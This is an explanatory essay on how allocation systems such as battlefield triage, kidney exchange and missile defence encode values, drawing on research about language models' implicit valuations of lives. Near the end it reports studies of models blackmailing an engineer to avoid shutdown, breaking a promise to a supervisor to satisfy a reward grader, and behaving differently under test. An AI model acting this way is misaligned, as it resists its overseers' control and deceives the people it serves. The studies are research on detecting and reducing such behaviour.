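The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tried to give machines the priorities of particular people. Its In the Moment programme began with battlefield triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the aim as algorithms that match the "key decision-making attributes of trusted humans". The programme focuses on cases where experts disagree and no answer is clearly right.

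The software company Kitware describes its system in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). Researchers first measure a person's attributes with a set of triage dilemmas. A language model then scores each possible action on those attributes, and a separate statistical step picks the action that best fits the person's profile. Unlike Autenrieb and Ostermann's prompt, this system produces scores that people can examine.

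The attributes can change who gets treated. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, the 2024 study behind one set of triage scenarios, allows the right setting to vary from person to person. In a demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025), researchers set a model to give high weight to "moral desert", meaning what patients deserve. The model chose to treat a person who had tried to stop a thief ahead of the thief.

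In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested whether medics prefer a machine that shares their priorities. They measured 64 military medical staff on four attributes: how strongly they favour patients who are not to blame for the situation, how strongly they favour their own unit, how much they protect themselves, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the current one. Each participant then saw decisions by algorithms that matched their profile to different degrees.

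Participants tended to trust an algorithm more when it matched them more closely, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either an algorithm matched to them or an unmatched baseline, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time. These results are compatible because even a small difference in trust can settle a choice between two options. Since participants had to delegate, the 85 per cent figure does not measure how many medics would have preferred to keep the decision for themselves.

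British researchers ran their own trials in October 2025, some in virtual reality. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by the British defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, reports that participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were assessing was an AI. This kept general attitudes to AI from affecting their answers, but it also meant the trials measured trust in a supposed colleague. Dstl was still analysing the results in March 2026. The American programme has moved on to cybersecurity, where Kitware says DARPA wants people to delegate 85 per cent of decisions, up from 60 per cent in the first phase.

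Willingness to delegate is a proxy for good decisions, but people could easily delegate to a machine that decides badly. A medic who favours soldiers from their own unit may happily hand over to a machine that does the same, which would raise the delegation rate without making any patient better off. The First Geneva Convention allows medics to treat one wounded person before another only for urgent medical reasons. That rule does not settle whom to treat first when patients are equally urgent, which is the case the British trials examined, but a machine copying a medic's loyalties would still need a firm limit to stop them from outweighing medical need. An air-defence program matched to its operator would need a similar limit if the operator cared more about one town than another.

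### The values language models put on lives

A language model may bring in priorities that nobody asked for. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or some other number in another. They then looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. For N lives in a given country they fitted the curve

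U(N) = a ln N + b

where U is the value the choices imply, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are numbers estimated separately for each country. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same U as a given number in another. If a is the same for both countries, a rate of ten to one means that their b values differ by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a.

For GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, the curves implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. Asking it directly might produce a denial of any such preference.

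If value rises with the logarithm of lives saved, saving 1,000 lives instead of 100 adds only as much value as saving ten instead of one. A defence that weighted towns this way would give large ones far too little extra protection, even if it treated every nationality alike.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the question format had created the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries in pairs. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, it ranked the countries unequally. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

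This is a good reason not to describe the ranking as the model's settled opinion. It is less reassuring for interceptor allocation, because a battery with one interceptor and two incoming missiles has no neutral option. A model with no preference should then favour each country about equally often, as a coin would, and GPT-4o did not. (Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment does not test the figure of ten to one.)

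Two studies from June 2026 repeated parts of the earlier work, using newer models. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, either with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

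The models' rankings of human-life outcomes were among the least stable. Between the two contexts that differed most, the correlation of these rankings averaged 0.71 across the models, the lowest of the six subjects tested. It was 0.42 for the Chinese model Qwen3-30B and 0.96 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A 2.47-fold shift in a model's values could easily change how it allocates interceptors. If a model valued towns A and B equally in one context but valued A 2.47 times as much as B in another, the best plan by its own values would move both interceptors from B to A. None of the contexts was military, so the study did not measure what effect a battery's prompt would have.

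In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether these preferences affect anything else a model does. They again found consistent rankings in seven models, including rankings of lives by nationality and religion. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked high or low if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to try hard raised the figure to 76.8 per cent, so the test could detect better work.

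The result is evidence against the idea that models secretly work towards the outcomes they prefer. But it gives little reassurance about interceptor allocation, because choosing which of two places to defend is much more like answering the original questions than writing an essay. An experiment could test whether preferences between countries affect allocation by giving a model identical attacks, changing only the names of the countries under attack, and counting how often its interceptor assignments change.

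### Deception, rare events and shared mistakes

Palmas's drones follow routes fixed in advance, and none is a decoy. A real attacker can watch how a defence behaves and change tactics, so a policy that works against fixed routes may not keep working. Training a simulated attacker alongside the defender helps, but that attacker can use only the tactics the simulator allows.

Simulated tests can miss rare failures even when the enemy does not adapt. If a policy makes a catastrophic mistake in one attack out of 1,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that 500 simulated attacks will include no such mistake. Running more simulations would solve this, but only for events the simulator can produce. Testers would never see the clock error at Dhahran in a simulator that begins every attack with a freshly started computer, or find out how a policy treats an airliner in one that contains only hostile drones.

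Imitation avoids some of these gaps if the demonstrations come from real operations, and it tolerates some human error. In tests on artificial scheduling problems, Gombolay and colleagues found that their program could still learn an expert's rule well when the expert chose wrongly up to 20 per cent of the time. Random errors like these tend to cancel out, but a program would learn mistakes that all the experts share. If it were trained on the decisions of sailors who followed the 1991 Navy manual, it would learn to treat a silent aircraft as an enemy when time was short. If a battery's map showed a village as open ground, the battery's records would contain no shots at rockets heading there, and a program that copied those decisions perfectly would also leave the village undefended.

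## Methods for specifying what an allocation system should value

Copying past decisions more accurately does not help if those decisions had the wrong aim. Health services face the same problem when they allocate scarce treatment. Their records are open to outside researchers, who have been able to compare what some of these allocation systems do with what they were meant to do.

### Health costs as a proxy for medical need

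Many American health systems run programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are scarce, so a commercial algorithm scores the patients. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted a doctor to consider enrolling them.

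At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

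The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost the following year without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which the researchers attribute to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. Patients who cannot get to a specialist cost little, so the algorithm gave them low scores.

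Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions on the same data, changing only the quantity to predict. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when they predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent Black when they predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The change worked against one of the programme's aims, saving money, because the highest-risk group then accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs instead of 16.5 per cent.

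The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2 per cent.

The number of recorded illnesses is also a proxy, since a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it is recorded, but it is much closer to the programme's purpose.

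To run a similar check, an air force could group the rockets that got through by the harm its software had predicted, then compare the actual casualties in different kinds of place. If the software estimated harm from past insurance claims, for example, a village of uninsured shacks would score low however many people lived there. The check would then show more casualties in the village than in a town with the same score.

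### Public judgements in kidney exchange

A kidney exchange lets patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. A committee usually sets the weights that give some patients priority. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried getting the weights from the public.

They first asked 100 people which characteristics a policy for allocating kidneys should and should not consider. Age was the most popular, with 80 people for it and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers then made eight patient profiles from these three characteristics and asked 289 other people to choose between every possible pair, 28 choices each. They fitted a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone chooses patient i over patient j is

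pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The fitted values of p became the weights.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 0.011 |
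| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The researchers used the weights only to break ties between plans that gave kidneys to the same number of patients. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the weights. With the weights, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the effect was on pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the weights with evenly spaced ones from 1 to 0.993 made very little difference, so the order of the profiles mattered much more than their exact weights.

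In the two-town example, the exact values matter because A should get the interceptors only if it is worth more than 1.5 times as much as B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a ratio of 1.5 when 60 per cent of people choose A. The battery would therefore defend A if 61 per cent chose it, and B if 59 per cent did.

But that percentage measures how many people favour A, while the right decision depends on how much more A matters. If nearly everyone thought A slightly more valuable, the survey would give A an enormous weight and the battery would defend it, even though their own values would favour defending B. Freedman and colleagues noted that a weight four times as large does not make a patient four times as important to save.

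They also objected to using their weights in a real exchange. The participants came from an online marketplace for small jobs, may not have been representative, and had no expert advice on matters such as the prognosis for skin cancer. The first survey had mentioned age as an example, which probably made age a more popular answer.

People's answers may not be stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants answered questions about kidney patients in ten separate sessions, and models trained on different sessions made significantly different predictions. Forced choices can also hide indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that extra training made language models agree with people more often and express indecision more often, but still not in the right cases.

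In a survey about towns, residents of the larger town could also outvote those of the smaller one every time. Surveys are probably more useful for learning which considerations people reject. If most people said that a village's legal status should not affect whether the defence protects it, ministers would have a good reason to remove legal status from the rule.

### Fixed limits instead of weights

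Some officials may not want to put a value on a town at all. They can instead set a limit that every plan must meet. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds limits of this kind to a standard weapon-assignment model, because a defence must stop some targets almost without fail. If ε is the highest acceptable chance of missing a target, and each of x identical interceptors has a kill probability of p, the plan must satisfy

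(1 − p)ˣ ≤ ε

Taking logarithms turns this into a linear condition, which solvers handle easily. With p at 0.8 and ε at 0.1, the crew has to fire two interceptors, the same number it needed to meet the Army's 10 per cent goal.

Suppose town B contains a chemical plant and ministers apply this limit to the missile heading there. Both interceptors must then go to B, however much A is worth. If A were worth 1,000 and B 60, the defence would give up an expected value of 640 to save 57.6. The ministers may want that, but they should know how much they could be giving up before they set the limit.

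Applying the same limit to all three missiles would take six interceptors, and the defence has two, so the solver would report that no plan is possible. Somebody must then write a fallback rule for which limit to break, which requires setting the priorities that the limits were supposed to avoid. A small error in the kill probability can also make a limit impossible to meet. If the kill probability is 0.68 instead of 0.8, two interceptors stop the missile with a probability of just under 0.9, which is too low even if the limit applies only to B.

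Limits work better when they forbid an action than when they guarantee a result. For example, a crew can always obey a ban on firing into an airline route by holding fire, though an attacker could exploit the ban.

### A guaranteed minimum for each group

Maximising the total can repeatedly leave out the same people. In kidney exchange they are often highly sensitised patients, whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017) puts their median wait at three times that of less sensitised patients. A guarantee for such a group usually reduces the total, and economists measure the reduction as the price of fairness:

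(best total − total under the guarantee) / best total

*Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) calculates that the overall loss from favouring hard-to-match patients is typically below 1 per cent in large exchanges. A large exchange offers many ways to rearrange the matches, so it can usually include one of these patients without losing many others.

With only two interceptors, there is far less room to rearrange the defence. A needs both interceptors to have any chance of survival, so no single plan gives both towns a chance, but a lottery between plans can. If A is worth 70 and B 60, always defending B saves 57.6 on average. Defending A in about 16 per cent of such attacks would give A a 10 per cent chance of survival and save 55.6 on average, 3.5 per cent less than always defending B. Defending A 60 per cent of the time would give both towns the same 38 per cent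 chance and save 49.9, or 13 per cent less.

Whether 13 per cent is too much depends on the moral arguments about numbers and fair chances, but the calculation gives ministers a figure to debate. The 3.5 per cent option seems a small sacrifice to make for a town that would otherwise lose out every time.

Defining the groups is harder. A guarantee for every recognised town would not cover an unrecognised village. An enemy can also greatly increase the number of interceptors needed to guarantee a result by firing more missiles. Giving a town at least a 50 per cent chance of survival takes one interceptor if one missile is heading for it, but 19 if there are ten. Guaranteeing each town a share of the interceptors instead would cap the number needed, though the share might be too small to save anyone.

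### Optimising across a range of weights

Ministers who cannot agree on an exact weight may still agree on a range. If B is worth 60 and everyone values A between 60 and 85, defending B is the best plan at every value in that range, so they do not need to agree on A's exact value. Checking whether one plan is best across the whole range is easy and would probably resolve many disputes.

If the value could be anywhere from 60 to 130, the best plan depends on which number planners choose. A common approach is to pick the plan with the best worst case, but which plan that is depends on how they measure the worst case.

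| Plan | Value saved if A is worth 60 | Value saved if A is worth 130 | Value lost if A is worth 60 | Value lost if A is worth 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend A | 38.4 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 106.8 |
| Defend B | 57.6 | 57.6 | 62.4 | 132.4 |

A planner who wants to maximise the worst-case value saved will defend B, because that saves at least 57.6, compared with 38.4 for A. A planner who wants to minimise the worst-case value lost will defend A, because that could lose at most 106.8, compared with 132.4 for B. The towns, missiles and range of weights are the same in both cases. "Cautious" software therefore contains a value judgement of its own, which ministers are unlikely to notice.

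A planner can also minimise the maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best possible result. Here that favours A, whose maximum regret is 19.2, compared with 25.6 for B. This method is easier to explain to residents than the other two, but it is sensitive to the ends of the range. If the upper limit were 110 instead of 130, it would favour B. Anyone who wanted to move the interceptors could do so by arguing for a more extreme upper limit.

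### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Designers often write an objective with certain situations in mind and forget others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat the objective it receives as evidence of what its designer wants, and consider the situations in which the designer expected to use it.

Their example is a robot that crosses a map to reach a target. The designer tests it on dirt and grass and gives it weights that make it prefer dirt. She never thinks about lava, so the weights she writes for lava mean nothing. A robot that follows them literally may drive into it. Inverse reward design asks which true objectives would have led her to write those weights, using the assumption that

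P(stated weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the robot would perform in the test setting if it followed the stated weights, as judged by the true weights. β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. Objectives that penalise lava and objectives that don't lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so both remain plausible. The robot then plans for the worst plausible case and goes around the lava.

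This worked reliably in simple simulated worlds. It also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, but it did less well when the robot first sorted the terrain into the designer's categories. That weakness matters for air defence because an air-defence system also sorts objects into categories before ranking them.

If one missile is heading for each of the two towns, each plan scores the same under a target-based rule as under an asset-based rule. Officers who had tested only such attacks could not tell which rule the engineers had installed. Software using inverse reward design would treat both rules as possible. When two missiles head for A, worth 70, and one for B, the target-based rule defends A and the asset-based rule defends B. The software could detect this disagreement and report it.

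However, it could not play safe as the robot does by avoiding the lava, because a battery that holds fire loses both towns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. A crew has no time to answer them during an attack, but engineers could search simulated attacks for disagreements and ask commanders about those in advance.

The researchers list other limits. Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. It also depends on a reference point for measuring results, as the choice between the two towns did. The method assumes that the designer makes fairly simple errors, and it fails if the true objective is not among the candidates. For example, if every candidate values only places on an official register, the software can never infer that an unregistered village matters. If officials left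 the village out on purpose, software that correctly inferred what they wanted would leave it out too.

### Publishing or auditing the rule

Outsiders can sometimes find a fault in a rule without knowing how it works. Since 2018, Britain has offered donor livers according to a score that predicts how much each patient would benefit. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, while survival after transplant did not worsen, and concluded that the scheme had met its objectives.

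AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes a liver specialist who said that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. It also reports that patient groups had warned of the bias and that a study in *The Lancet* confirmed it in 2024. Both accounts can be right, because a scheme can reduce deaths overall and still give one age group almost no chance. One likely reason is that the score counts only the life gained over five years, which leaves out most of what a young patient stands to gain.

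Publishing an air force's map would help residents in the same way, but it would also give the enemy a list of undefended places. Publishing the definition behind the map would be less dangerous, because an enemy with satellite pictures would learn something from it, but much less than from the map. If Israel's defence minister had said in 2021 how close together houses must stand to form a "continuous cluster of buildings", villagers could have measured whether their own houses qualified. A government that used a lottery could publish the odds and keep each draw secret.

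Auditors with security clearance could see more. The tests suggested earlier for language models would also work on a battery's software. An auditor could swap the names in one test and, in the other, raise A's value until the plan changes. If the plan changes at 60 instead of 90, the battery is using the target-based rule. Neither test would take long or require publishing anything.

Real casualty records are harder to use because there are few of them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased of three health measures using 1,024 patient records, 3 per cent of those available. Most wars do not produce even a thousand comparable rocket impacts in each kind of place.

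A secret audit also requires residents to trust the auditor, so the auditor should come from outside the air force and be able to report to a court or parliament. The audit needs repeating whenever stocks, maps or software change. If auditors always use the same simulated attacks, engineers may adjust the rule to perform well against those attacks in particular.

### Training that passes the test

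An engineer could make a target-based rule pass the two-town test by cutting the value of each missile heading for A from 70 to 11. The rule would then correctly assign both interceptors to the missile heading for B. But if the next attack sent only one missile at each town, the same rule would again assign both to B's missile and leave A undefended. This would save an average of 57.6, compared with 104 if each town had one interceptor. An asset-based rule would handle both cases correctly.

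Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe a similar problem with language models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their test put a model in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of refusing to act unethically in similar situations, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons cut the rate to about 3 per cent.

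However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Training on examples in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas lowered the test score about as much as the largest set of test-like cases did, with roughly a twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

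Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than training it on examples alone. The evidence is encouraging, but Anthropic was assessing its own models and the audits were automated. The lesson for an interceptor rule is to withhold some test attacks from the engineers who tune it.

A model can also learn to satisfy the automated grader that scores its answers during reinforcement learning. The grader usually rewards what the developers want, so good answers do not show whether the model is following the grader or the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training.

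Researchers trained copies of each version of an AI model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when trained on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

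The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the notable change is the drop to 9 per cent. Its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers in tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice of quotation marks. Choices between users and developers changed much less. Højmark and colleagues caution that this was a single training run, that most tasks were short, and that the invented documents could have changed the models in other ways.

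Suppose a military trained a model to allocate interceptors, using a grader that rewarded the interception rate. In exercises with one missile per town, the model might do everything the commanders wanted. In the two-town attack, firing at the missiles aimed at A destroys 1.6 missiles on average, while firing both interceptors at the missile aimed at B destroys 0.96. A model that followed the grader would defend A, even if A was worth only 70. The military could test for this in advance by repeating the experiment with documents in which the grader rewards a different allocation from the one the commanders want.

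### How far a language model resembles an interceptor rule

In both cases people choose something measurable, improve a system's score on it, and check the result in a limited set of situations. The score can leave out something they care about, and the tests can fail to reveal the omission. Some methods therefore carry over, such as comparing results between groups and testing on unfamiliar situations.

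The differences affect how people can fix a mistake. An engineer who finds the wrong value for A in an ordinary rule can change one number and calculate what will happen. A language model's priorities are spread across billions of numbers, and training it to do better in one situation may change little elsewhere, or change too much. An ordinary rule has no representation of the officer testing it, but a language model may have one and may behave differently when it recognises a test. However, unlike a table of weights, a language model can learn from explanations and written principles.

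### The case against the comparison

Air defence is an unusual kind of allocation because a commander has the authority to set priorities, the system can do little except fire or hold fire, and an enemy is trying to exploit its choices. A single set of weights would make little sense for a general AI system, which helps millions of people write, study, program and run businesses. These people want different things, and the system can usually answer one of them without denying an answer to another.

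An air force faces an enemy, which can justify keeping its map secret. An AI company has much less reason to hide the principles it trains a model to follow, because most requests do not come from an attacker. Some users do try to misuse AI systems, however, so companies may need to keep particular safeguards secret.

Air defences and language models differ less in who has authority over them. Having one commander makes it clear who decides, but doesn't make the decision fair. Israel's generals and ministers disagreed about what Iron Dome should protect, and the residents who bore the risk had no vote on which areas it covered. Language models also answer to several parties at once, which is why Højmark and colleagues had to distinguish between users, developers and graders.

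The comparison is therefore poor for an AI system that helps someone write a letter, but much better for one that allocates hospital beds or emergency crews. If two towns call for help and two ambulances are available, dispatch software must also either split them or send both to one town. In this case, there is no enemy to justify keeping the rule secret from residents.
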